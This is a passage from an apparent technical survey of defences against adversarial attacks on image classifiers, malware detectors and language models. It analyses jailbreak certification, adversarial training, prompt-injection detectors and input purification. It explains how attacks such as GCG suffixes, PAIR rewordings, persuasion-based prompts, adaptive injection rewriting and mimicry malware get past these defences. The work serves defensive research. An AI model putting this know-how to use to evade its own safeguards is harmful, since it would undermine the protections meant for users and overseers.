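For ten copies and an ε of 5%, the paper's bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper calls it tight, but an exact calculation gives a minimum of about 0.70.

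The theorem holds for any majority vote, but it doesn't show that α is high for a real attack. To link α to the amount of alteration q, Lin and colleagues assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a quantity can change, but their argument needs α to rise at a minimum rate. They also assume that the repair step increases L. The proof doesn't rule out an attacker finding a prompt that still works after the text is altered and a model repairs it.

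### Certifying detection by erasing text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, which erases parts of a prompt, runs a safety filter on what remains, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. The defence does not assume that adversarial suffixes are fragile.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on the versions with the last 1 to 20 tokens erased. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the defence rejects the prompt, whatever tokens the attacker added.

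The guarantee requires a lot of computation when the added text can be anywhere in the prompt. A 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens at unknown places has 166,751 versions to check. The guarantee also covers only added text. A reworded request no longer contains the original, so erasing words can't recover it. Erase-and-check still did best against PAIR in tests by Lin and colleagues, but no certificate covers that result.

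The filter can block harmless prompts because it checks several versions of each one, and any version can raise a false alarm. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is an ordinary computing question, but it looks much worse with the last two words erased. This probably explains why the share of instructions followed fell by half. The guarantee that the filter will catch harmful requests doesn't extend to letting harmless ones through.

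### Worst-case bounds

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses strong attacks to get an upper limit on the robustness of defences, and certificates to get a lower one.

The first tests covered four deterministic defences, which treat a given prompt the same way every time: a filter for improbable text, examples of refusals, a reminder to behave safely and an optimised safety prompt. With adversarial suffixes made for an undefended Llama 3, the defended model refused 98% to 100% of 50 harmful requests. When the attacker could optimise the suffix against the complete defence, it refused none. Across three models, the refusal rate under this stronger attack was at most 2% with any of the four defences. The judge counted refusal phrases, so some answers that it did not count as refusals may still have been useless to an attacker.

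SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the requests under the same attack. Chen and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, because randomness can make successful suffixes harder to find without removing them. They therefore calculated certificates for defences that use random changes.

These certificates cover a detector that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, because certifying written answers remains difficult in practice. In one version, the defence hides each token with probability β, runs the detector on many such copies and records the share it calls harmful, p. If an attacker replaces d tokens, that share is still at least

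$$p-(1-\beta^d)$$

This has the same form as the bound for overwritten bytes, with hidden tokens in place of deleted ones.

With β at 0.1, this lower bound shrinks quickly. Even if p is 1, replacing four tokens could reduce the share to 0.0001. The defence therefore raises an alarm if as few as 46 copies in a million look harmful. Chen and colleagues ran a million copies per prompt to estimate the share. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts but didn't measure the false-alarm rate on a separate set. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero in the configurations they examined.

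For short harmful requests, the best average certificate was 2.02 replaced tokens, with GPT-4o as the detector and tokens replaced at random rather than hidden. The same method applied to characters, as in SmoothLLM, certified 3.84 replaced characters. Neither certificate covers inserted or deleted text.

Much larger certificates would make little sense for such short prompts. If a request is harmful only because it names both a dangerous action and a target, replacing those two words can make it harmless, which changes the correct answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens could change before this became possible, and got an average of 2.12. For requests repeated five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the certificates reached only 6.84. Random changes are more likely to hide something important in a long prompt, which limits what the method can prove.

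A separate test left the first ten tokens unchanged and smoothed the rest of the request and some padding. The best average certificate at the usual setting covered 6.57 replaced tokens, while the attack suffixes were 20 tokens long. Hiding half of the tokens raised the average to 12.35.

### The part that came from images

SmoothLLM uses the procedure from image smoothing, but not the theorem. Robey and colleagues say the two methods share an intuition but aren't directly comparable. The image theorem requires only the votes, whereas SmoothLLM's formula, its probabilistic version and the disrupt-and-rectify theorem all require the rate at which an attack fails after random changes, which depends on the attacker.

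Chen and colleagues show that a detector's robustness can be proved from its votes alone, but such a proof would do little for SmoothLLM at its usual settings. If a defence hid 5% of the characters and followed the majority, then under the bound, replacing one character could reduce the share of correct votes from 100% to 5%, so the proof couldn't certify the result against even a single typing error.

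## Adversarial training on word vectors in language models

Smoothing leaves the language model unchanged. The alternative is to retrain the model to refuse jailbreaks, but searching for strong jailbreaks is slow. R2D2, an early example, searches for new GCG suffixes throughout training. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) puts its training time at 16 hours on eight graphics processors for a model with seven billion parameters. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) estimates that even the fastest gradient-based searches take about a minute of processor time per example. At that rate, one pass through the paper's 19,157 training examples would take more than 300 hours.

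Continuous adversarial training uses PGD to shift a prompt's embeddings directly, as it would shift pixel values, instead of searching for adversarial text. This takes only a few quick steps, but most of the shifted vectors match no token, so nobody could type the prompts the model trains on. Training on impossible examples had mixed results for malware detectors, so it is unclear how well this method protects language models against prompts people can type.

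### The training objective

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) traces adversarial training on word vectors to text classifiers by Miyato and colleagues in 2017 and Zhu and colleagues in 2020, who shifted the vectors mainly to improve performance on ordinary text. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues turned the method into a defence against jailbreaks, and two other groups developed latent adversarial training, which shifts the numbers in the model's hidden layers instead of the word vectors.

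Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective of continuous training as follows, here with separate letters for ordinary questions and answers:

$$\min_\theta \left\{ -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\tilde y)} \log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)} \log p_\theta(v \mid u) \right\}$$

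$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

Here x is a harmful request, y a harmful answer and ỹ a safe reply. E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for the request. PGD searches for the shift δ* that maximises the probability of the harmful answer, moving each token's vector by at most ε. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to favour the safe reply despite that shift. If the safe reply is 99 times as likely as the harmful one, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6. A shift that makes them equally likely reduces it to 0, and training is meant to raise it again.

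This is the min-max formula from image research with a second term added. A model could do well on the first term by refusing everything, so the second term rewards it for giving the right answer v to an ordinary question u. The weight α balances the two terms. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary questions because it compares the retrained model's answers with the original model's.

The changes allowed in training differ from those in real jailbreaks. Training can shift the embedding of every token in the request slightly, but it keeps the number of tokens fixed. GCG appends a suffix of new tokens to the unchanged request, while PAIR rewrites the whole request. Training on shifted embeddings can protect against either attack only if the protection generalises well beyond the changes used in training.

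### Why it might protect against real text

Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score is above zero, and one request has a score of 2. Replacing a certain word moves its embedding by a distance of 1. If the score falls by 5 per unit of distance, the replacement lowers it to −3 and the model complies. Training that limits embedding shifts to 0.5 never includes that replacement, but it does include a shift of 0.5, found using PGD, that lowers the score to −0.5. Training therefore has to make the score less sensitive to shifts. If the score ends up falling by only 1.5 per unit, the real replacement lowers it to 0.5 and the model still refuses. This works only if the score keeps falling this slowly beyond the limit, which the training doesn't guarantee.

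Fu and Wang proved a related result for a much simpler model. Its prompt contains N worked examples, each a vector x with a number y calculated from it by a linear rule. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict y for a new x. The model has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps, and an embedding matrix W that converts each x into another vector. Training shifts the converted vectors by up to ε. The test attack shifts the last M of the original vectors by up to ρ, as a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. Apart from constant factors, the model's error under attack is at most

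$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The singular values σᵢ of the trained matrix W measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If W has two singular values, both equal to 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, and raising it from 0 to 2 divides the term by 17. In this model, training against larger shifts to the embeddings lowers the limit on the error caused by changes to the input.

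The result is too weak to support Fu and Wang's claim that it explains why continuous training works on language models. The inputs in their model can take any value, so the test attack is continuous, as in training, and the proof doesn't cover tokens or reworded prompts. The singular values are those of the trained matrix and may change with ε, in which case a larger ε might not lower the limit.

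Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shows that its predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. No attack can mislead a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The constant is large enough to allow for this model's errors, so the bound can't show whether a model has become robust or merely unresponsive.

Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to the training objective, because the bound is smaller when these values are neither very large nor very small. On Llama 2, this cut GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna, it greatly improved ordinary answers but raised PAIR's success rate from 7.8% to 16.0%. The experiment only weakly supports the theory, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight α from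 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain the better ordinary answers. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect.

### Protection against suffixes and rewordings

Continuous training protects against real suffixes. Dékány and colleagues applied it to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and GCG's success rate fell from 47.5–70% to 5–12.5%. But PAIR, which rewords the request, succeeded on 65–72.5% of requests. On Llama 3, its success rate was 67.5% before training and 70% afterwards. A plausible reason is that a suffix leaves the harmful request in place and only disturbs how the model processes it, an effect that small shifts in the word vectors can imitate. A reworded request may be too far from the original for training on small shifts to help.

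Fu and Wang had better results against PAIR, cutting its success rate from 41.8% to 5.0% with continuous training on a similar Llama 3 model. The two teams used different training settings and tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Fu and Wang's model also became much less useful. A judge model rated its answers better than an older reference model's 86.0% of the time before the training and 45.7% after. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a general decline in its answers.

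Dékány and colleagues propose MixAT, which combines continuous changes with real text. It first rewords a harmful request using PAP, a set of 40 persuasion strategies, and then uses PGD to shift the embeddings of the reworded version. The allowed changes therefore include all points within a distance ε of any rewording, not just those near the original request. By default, half the training batches start from rewordings and half from plain requests.

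The table shows the results on Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates in per cent. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven tests produced a harmful answer. The next column gives how often, in per cent, the model answered harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, such as questions that use a violent word in an innocent sense.

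| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100 | 98.8 | – |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 | $192 |
| Continuous | 12.5 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 | $20 |
| PAP rewordings | 55.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 | $9 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | $80 |

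Training on rewordings alone left the model open to GCG, and training on continuous changes alone left it open to PAIR. MixAT, which combines the two in the same example, defended against both. It left 15.0% of requests open to at least one attack, compared with 22.5% when training alternated between the two. The test had only 40 harmful requests, so this is a difference of three requests. The paper's text gives MixAT's figure as 12.5% rather than 15.0%, a difference of one request.

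MixAT used less compute than continuous training only because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, since each step took about 50% longer. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples more than halved GCG's remaining advantage but multiplied the compute by about seven. The examples also have to be regenerated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated them all in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded against Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%.

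MixAT training made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Llama 3 answered 40% of them, down from 98% before training, and the two larger models answered 40% and 47%. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Latent adversarial training involved a similar trade-off on Zephyr. One version still answered 93% of harmless requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of harmful ones. Another version reduced that figure to 52.5%, but its score on a four-option knowledge test fell from 56% to 23%, about the level expected from guessing.

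A later method, described in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to shifted prompts on which the model does badly. If three prompts have losses of 1, 1 and 4, ordinary training gives each a third of the weight. The new method uses exponential weights, which could give the third prompt 91%. On Mistral, another model with seven billion parameters, this weighting reduced the average attack success rate from 10.0% to 5.6% for continuous training and from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO. The tests included GCG and human-written jailbreaks but left out PAIR and PAP, so they don't show whether the weighting helps against the rewordings that continuous training handles worst.

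### Two results on prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for an AI agent in emails, web pages or other material that the agent reads but its user didn't write. The attacker can reword the instructions freely as long as the agent still carries out the attacker's task. Two studies from 2026 tried continuous training against these attacks and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

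Liu and colleagues (August 2026) built a detector that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them. An existing encoder turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers. It also processes the user's request and the whole document twice, once with the sentence and once without it, and the difference between the two results gives another 1,024 numbers. The same sentence can therefore look harmless in one document and out of place in another. A small classifier uses all 2,048 numbers to decide whether the sentence is malicious.

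For continuous training, a single gradient step shifts these numbers to make a malicious sentence look harmless. No number can move by more than a quarter of the average size of the numbers in its half of the vector. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier on malicious sentences that a language model had reworded. They tested the detector on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn, against an attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds in response to the defended agent's behaviour. The table shows the attack success rate and the share of tasks completed without an attack. The percentages in the first column are the weights given to adversarial examples in training.

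| Detector's training | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 52.5% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary training | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| Shifted vectors, 1% | 4.2% | 49.4% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Reworded sentences, 1% | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| Shifted vectors, 5% | 2.1% | 44.0% | 2.9% | 7.0% |
| Reworded sentences, 5% | 0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

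Training on shifted word vectors worked almost as well as training on real rewordings, so Liu and colleagues conclude that continuous training is effective here. But ordinary training had already stopped most of the attacks. Both kinds of adversarial training reduced successful attacks further, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, and far fewer on AgentDyn. At a weight of 5%, it completed almost none there, presumably because the detector was removing sentences the agent needed.

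The SecPO study (October 2026) trained the language model itself to ignore injected instructions. It started from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains a model on injections written from fixed templates. For the continuous version, Chen and colleagues added ten vectors to each written injection. The vectors began as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and", and were adjusted over five or ten gradient steps to make the model obey the injection. Chen and colleagues used three placements for the vectors (at random places in the injection, between sentences, and at the end), which gave six configurations when combined with the two step counts.

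None of the six did better than training on text alone. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, their attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on text alone and 98.1% for the undefended model. Ten steps always gave more protection than five, but with the vectors between sentences, the extra steps also reduced the model's score on a difficult knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9%.

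These figures come from six fixed ways of inserting an injection, against which text training already worked well. Against three adaptive attacks, the same text-trained model failed 85% to 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not report how the continuous versions performed against these adaptive attacks, so it is unclear whether the extra vectors would have helped against them.

| | Context-aware detector | SecPO's continuous trial |
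|---|---|---|
| Task | Label a sentence as malicious or harmless | Write a reply that ignores the injection |
| Trained model | Small classifier | Language model with eight billion parameters |
| Shifted numbers | Summary of a sentence and its context | Ten extra word vectors |
| Compared with | Ordinary training and reworded sentences | Injections from fixed templates |
| Test attack | Adaptive rewriting | Fixed templates |

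The kind of vector may explain part of the difference. A sentence encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so a small shift in its output may roughly imitate a rewording. Adding ten nearly meaningless words to an injection imitates a rewording poorly. The detector also has a much simpler job, since it has to separate two classes, while the language model has to keep writing good answers.

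The studies also used different comparisons. The detector's continuous training looked good compared with no adversarial training, while SecPO's looked poor compared with a strong text-trained model on an easy test. In each study, training on real text worked about as well as training on shifted vectors, or better. To separate the possible explanations, researchers would need to test both kinds of training on the same model against the same adaptive attacks.

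Chen and colleagues went back to text for their main defence. For each training example, a commercial language model proposed rewordings of the injection, and a second one judged how well they worked on the model in training. After 240 attempts, the model trained on the best one. The run took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors. They also replaced the usual training loss, which compares the new model with the original model's reaction to the injected text. Their loss uses the original model's reaction to the clean text:

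$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_{\text{new}}(\text{injected}) - m_{\text{old}}(\text{clean})\,]\big), \qquad m(t) = \log\frac{P(\text{correct reply}\mid t)}{P(\text{obedient reply}\mid t)}$$

The margin m measures how strongly a model prefers the correct reply, which does the user's task, to the obedient one, which follows the injection. The loss compares the new model's margin on the injected text with the original model's margin on the clean text. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Suppose the original model prefers the correct reply by 100 to 1 on clean text and the obedient one by 100 to 1 on injected text. If the new model prefers the correct reply by 10 to 1 on injected text, it does far better than the original did on the same text, so the usual loss gives the example a weight of only 0.33. But its preference for the correct reply is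 still weaker than the original's was on clean text, so the new loss gives the example a larger weight of 0.56.

With the usual loss, training on these stronger text attacks cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it to 12.3%. Ordinary abilities stayed about the same. The saved injections also protected a larger model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters. An adaptive attack with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of 80 agent tasks, compared with 78.8% when the model was trained on fixed templates. Text-based adversarial training is therefore feasible, though it takes a lot of compute, which weakens the main argument for shifting vectors instead.

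### Models that also read images

In a model that accepts images, an attacker can manipulate continuous inputs directly. LLaVA-1.5, for example, converts a picture into numbers with an image encoder called CLIP. A small network called a projector then turns these numbers into vectors that the language model processes alongside its word embeddings. By changing pixels slightly, an attacker can move those vectors to places that correspond to no word, which is impossible with a typed prompt. The attacker is still limited to vectors that some picture can produce.

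A defender can apply adversarial training to the image encoder alone, with the usual limits on pixel changes, and use it in place of CLIP. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examined three such encoders in LLaVA-1.5. They used PGD to find pixel changes that made the model answer a question about a picture wrongly, then showed the same altered picture to versions with other encoders but the same projector and language model. They counted only picture-question pairs that every version had handled correctly before the attack.

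Attacks made on ordinary CLIP barely transferred to the robust encoders, but attacks made on one robust encoder did transfer to others. Tests on image classifiers, with changes of up to 4/255, showed the same pattern. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. Between four robust classifiers of different designs, attacks transferred 5.8% of the time on average, which is still low, partly because these classifiers resisted even most direct attacks.

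To find the cause, Wang and colleagues marked each pixel value by whether raising it would noticeably increase the loss, noticeably reduce it or do neither. The resulting maps were noisy and had little in common for ordinary encoders, while for robust encoders the sensitive pixels clustered on meaningful parts of the picture, such as the main object. Adversarial training seems to remove the scattered weaknesses that differ between encoders and leave the ones they share.

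Keeping a robust encoder secret may therefore protect a company less than it expects, because an attacker can prepare adversarial images using a published encoder. But the experiment made transfer easier by keeping the rest of the model identical. An attacker who doesn't know the company's language model or projector would probably do worse.

Training on text can also protect a model against some attacks delivered through images. Chen and colleagues tested their Qwen model against an adaptive attack that writes instructions on an image and keeps revising them, with up to 1,600 attempts per case. The attack never succeeded in any of three tests, but it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the version trained on fixed templates. Their model had trained only on written injections, so it had evidently become better at ignoring instructions in both untrusted text and untrusted images. However,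 legible words on an image are still language, and the test did not include the small pixel changes that Wang and colleagues used.

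## Cleaning the input before the model reads it

Purification puts a generative model in front of the existing model, which stays unchanged. The generative model has learned what ordinary inputs look like, and it rebuilds each input. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the content. A defender can add purification to an existing classifier without knowing which attack to expect. Defense-GAN, which did badly on program traces, was an early example. The rebuilt input must be more faithful for a chatbot, which has to answer it, than for a malware detector, which needs only enough information to give the right label.

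### Diffusion purification of images

Diffusion models learn to generate pictures by removing noise. During training, random noise gradually covers each picture, and the network learns to reverse the process. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a purifier called DiffPure:

1. Add noise to the input image up to a chosen level t*, between 0 and 1.
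2. Run the diffusion model from t* back to 0, removing the noise a little at a time.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first step turns the input x_a into

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. Suppose α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The picture keeps 95% of its strength and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A change of 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale is now about 0.06, a fifth of the noise, so the noise mostly hides it. The outline of a cat covers many pixels and survives, and the diffusion model fills in plausible detail.

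Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images, taken as two distributions, never become easier to tell apart as the noise increases. But more noise also destroys more of the picture. With high probability, the L2 distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most

$$\lVert\varepsilon_a\rVert + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

Here ε_a is the attacker's change, γ grows with t*, and the two C's do not depend on t*. Without noise, the limit equals the size of the attacker's change, and adding noise only raises it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that purification removes an attack. The evidence that it does comes from experiments.

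On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack and classified 89.02% of unaltered images correctly. The best model of the same design that was adversarially trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 65.24%. DiffPure's advantage was greater against kinds of change that adversarial training had not included. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for a different network.

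| Defence | L-infinity | L2 | Slight distortions of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training, distortions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure was too slow for real-time use, and Nie and colleagues warned that it could not deal with changes to colour.

### Stronger attacks on DiffPure

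An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Many tests of purifiers therefore used a shortcut called BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but ignores it when computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues found that BPDA works against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image nearly unchanged, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. BPDA was also the weaker attack in the DiffPure paper. At one noise level, the purifier kept 81.40% robust accuracy against BPDA and 70.64% against AutoAttack, for which Nie and colleagues computed gradients through the whole process.

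Even the lower figure is probably too high. Nie and colleagues computed their gradients by solving a second equation, which is accurate only if numerical error is small. *ADBM* (2024) judged existing adaptive tests insufficient and built a stronger one, which recomputes the intermediate steps to get the full gradient and averages over many random runs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

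Randomness also contributed to DiffPure's score. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising deterministic, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Random denoising may remove more of the attack, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to find changes that work. Wang and colleagues report that purification mostly smooths the attacker's changes and rarely restores the classifier's original response.

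Another attack, DiffBreak, uses changes that vary gradually across the picture. Denoisers remove fine grain well, but a gradual change resembles ordinary light and shade. *TARO* (2026) tested a DiffPure-type purifier against DiffBreak on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 0.0%. This figure isn't comparable with the 70.64%, because DiffBreak limits its changes by visual similarity instead of a norm, but it does show that the purifier's protection against unfamiliar changes has limits.

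### Masked words in place of noise

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) uses blanks instead of noise. BERT was trained partly to predict hidden words, so it can fill gaps in a sentence. The defence makes several copies of a text, hides random words or inserts extra blanks, and uses BERT to fill them. It then classifies every copy and averages the results. The defence saves time by filling each copy only once, whereas DiffPure denoises a picture in many steps.

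The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary BERT and then with the defence. TextFooler could choose from either 12 or 50 replacements for each word.

| Texts | Unaltered | TextFooler, 12 choices | TextFooler, 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.1 → 93.0 | 20.4 → 81.5 | 2.8 → 51.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 92.0 → 90.6 | 32.8 → 61.5 | 19.4 → 34.9 |

An attacker with 50 choices can use words further from the original meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct for some of those texts. The gains may be smaller on news because the news items average 40 words and the reviews 220, which gives BERT less context for its guesses on news. Purification may not account for all the gains, since Li and colleagues also trained their model on shifted word vectors.

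In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) dropped the adversarial training and used separate models for filling blanks and classifying. Their method also worked against misspellings. It hides 30% of the words in each copy, so a single altered word remains in about 70% of the copies. Since most copies keep that word, changing the words around it must often be enough to break the attack. The method therefore depends on attacks being fragile, as SmoothLLM does.

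The low masking rate also makes a guarantee difficult, because the votes alone can't certify an answer against even one change. The same is true of SmoothLLM at its usual settings. Gietz and Kalita offer a certificate for a number of changed words, but at this masking rate it has to use more information than the votes.

Filling in the blanks can also change the meaning. If the defence hides "not" in "the film was not good", BERT may well replace it with "very". Combining many copies makes such a mistake less likely to determine the answer.

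The closest counterpart to DiffPure in text is DiffuseDef, described in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). DiffuseDef adds noise to the vector that a text encoder produces, then removes the noise in several steps before classification. The image method needs little change because the vector is continuous, but the process doesn't produce a cleaned sentence that a person could check or a chatbot could answer.

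Alotaibi and Ahmed catalogued 50 papers on diffusion and adversarial attacks and found only four diffusion-style defences for text or for models that combine text and images. They found that nobody had tested any of the four with an adaptive attack that computes gradients through the purifier. TextFooler queries the defended classifier, but its search doesn't account for random masking. The robustness reported for text could therefore drop under stronger tests, as DiffPure's did.

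### Cleaning the features of an app

A malware purifier can work on the feature vector alone, without producing a working program, because the detector only has to output a label. In the toy detector described earlier, a purifier might delete "displays a map" and leave the location request that the map component needed. There might be no sensible app with that vector, but this wouldn't matter if the detector correctly labelled it as malware.

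Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *MalPurifier*, built a purifier for Android apps with 10,000 features, each recording whether something is present. It is a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an altered vector and tries to reconstruct the original. During training, it receives malware with changes of increasing strength, from none to the worst that a gradient search can find. These changes only add features, such as unused permissions. It also receives harmless apps with about 0.1% of their features flipped at random, so that it learns to leave ordinary variation alone. The training loss is

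$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,d(x,\hat{x}) + 0.5\,d\big(F(x),F(\hat{x})\big)$$

where x is the original vector, x̂ the purified one, d the mean squared difference and F the detector's internal representation. The second term favours a reconstruction that the detector processes like the original, even if some individual features differ.

The table compares the purifier with one form of adversarial training on two collections of apps. The last column gives the share of malware caught under the most successful white-box attack.

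| Apps and defence | Accuracy, unaltered | False alarms | Lowest detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, none | 98.72% | 0.51% | 0% |
| Drebin, adversarial training | 95.84% | 4.01% | 41.84% |
| Drebin, MalPurifier | 97.00% | 2.55% | 90.91% |
| Androzoo, none | 99.23% | 0.32% | 0% |
| Androzoo, adversarial training | 97.95% | 3.54% | 14.94% |
| Androzoo, MalPurifier | 98.57% | 2.30% | 97.44% |

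The purifier increased false alarms fivefold on Drebin and sevenfold on Androzoo, a serious problem for a product that scans mostly harmless apps. The robustness figures also look too good. On Drebin, the detector with the purifier caught 95.08% of malware without an attack and exactly 95.08% under 11 of the 17 white-box attacks. Four other attacks raised the detection rate, one of them to 100%. An attacker who knows the defence can always leave the malware unchanged, so attacks that make it easier to catch are evidently working badly. One possible cause is the purifier's sigmoid units, whose gradients can shrink almost to zero.

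A mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble a particular harmless app, was much more successful. Accuracy against it was at most 60%, and fell further when the attacker had more harmless apps to imitate. Zhou and colleagues explain that the purifier tends to restore such malware to a harmless form. They concede that an adaptive attacker might get round the defence, for example by planting a small malicious function in a harmless app.

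In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the altered app crashed. They used a different set of features and retrained the purifier with 500 disguised apps added to its training data. It caught between 78.7% and 94.4% of the malware under five attacks, but four of these attacks were limited to ten queries per app.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a diffusion model as the purifier. It did slightly better than the autoencoder on unaltered Androzoo apps but much worse under attack. The image method did not transfer well in this simple form, but the network was small, so the result doesn't rule out diffusion for malware.

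### Rewording a chatbot's prompt

A chatbot's purifier has to preserve the user's request. Paraphrasing can remove a nonsensical suffix because it adds nothing to the meaning. But if someone presents a harmful request as a scene in a novel, an accurate paraphrase will keep that request. Removing it would require judging whether the request is safe, which goes beyond cleaning the text.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open models and tested paraphrasing on two of them. Each of the two reworded the prompt before answering it. Ten of the 20 test prompts encoded or otherwise disguised the request, and the other ten asked the model to play an unrestricted character. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 5%. On Mistral, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it, a difference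 of only two prompts.

These figures are provisional because the automatic judge counted refusals written with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. In the study's main experiment, at least 49 of the successes recorded against Llama 3.1 were refusals of this kind. The judge also counted many answers as successes when the model had failed to decode the request.

Niloy and Rahaman suggest that paraphrasing may remove wording that Mistral's refusals depend on, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that the two models treat undisguised requests differently. A second automatic judge rated Mistral's answers to 46% of direct harmful requests as at least partly harmful, and none of Llama 3.1's. But this judge was lenient, and a non-expert found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check. Removing a disguise helps only if the model would refuse the plain request. On a model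 that often complies, a clear paraphrase could even make an encoded request easier to answer.

A reminder to refuse harmful requests, placed before the prompt, did at least as well. It cut the attack success rate to 10% on Mistral and 5% on Llama 3.1 without a second call to the model. Paraphrasing blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but the researchers did not check whether it preserved the prompts' meaning.

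### Pictures combined with text

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) defends models that answer questions about pictures. It takes a diffusion model that edits images according to written instructions and trains it on pairs of attacked and clean pictures to remove the attacker's changes. A separate language model writes a short prefix for the user's question. Because the defence only adds to the text, it would leave a malicious question intact.

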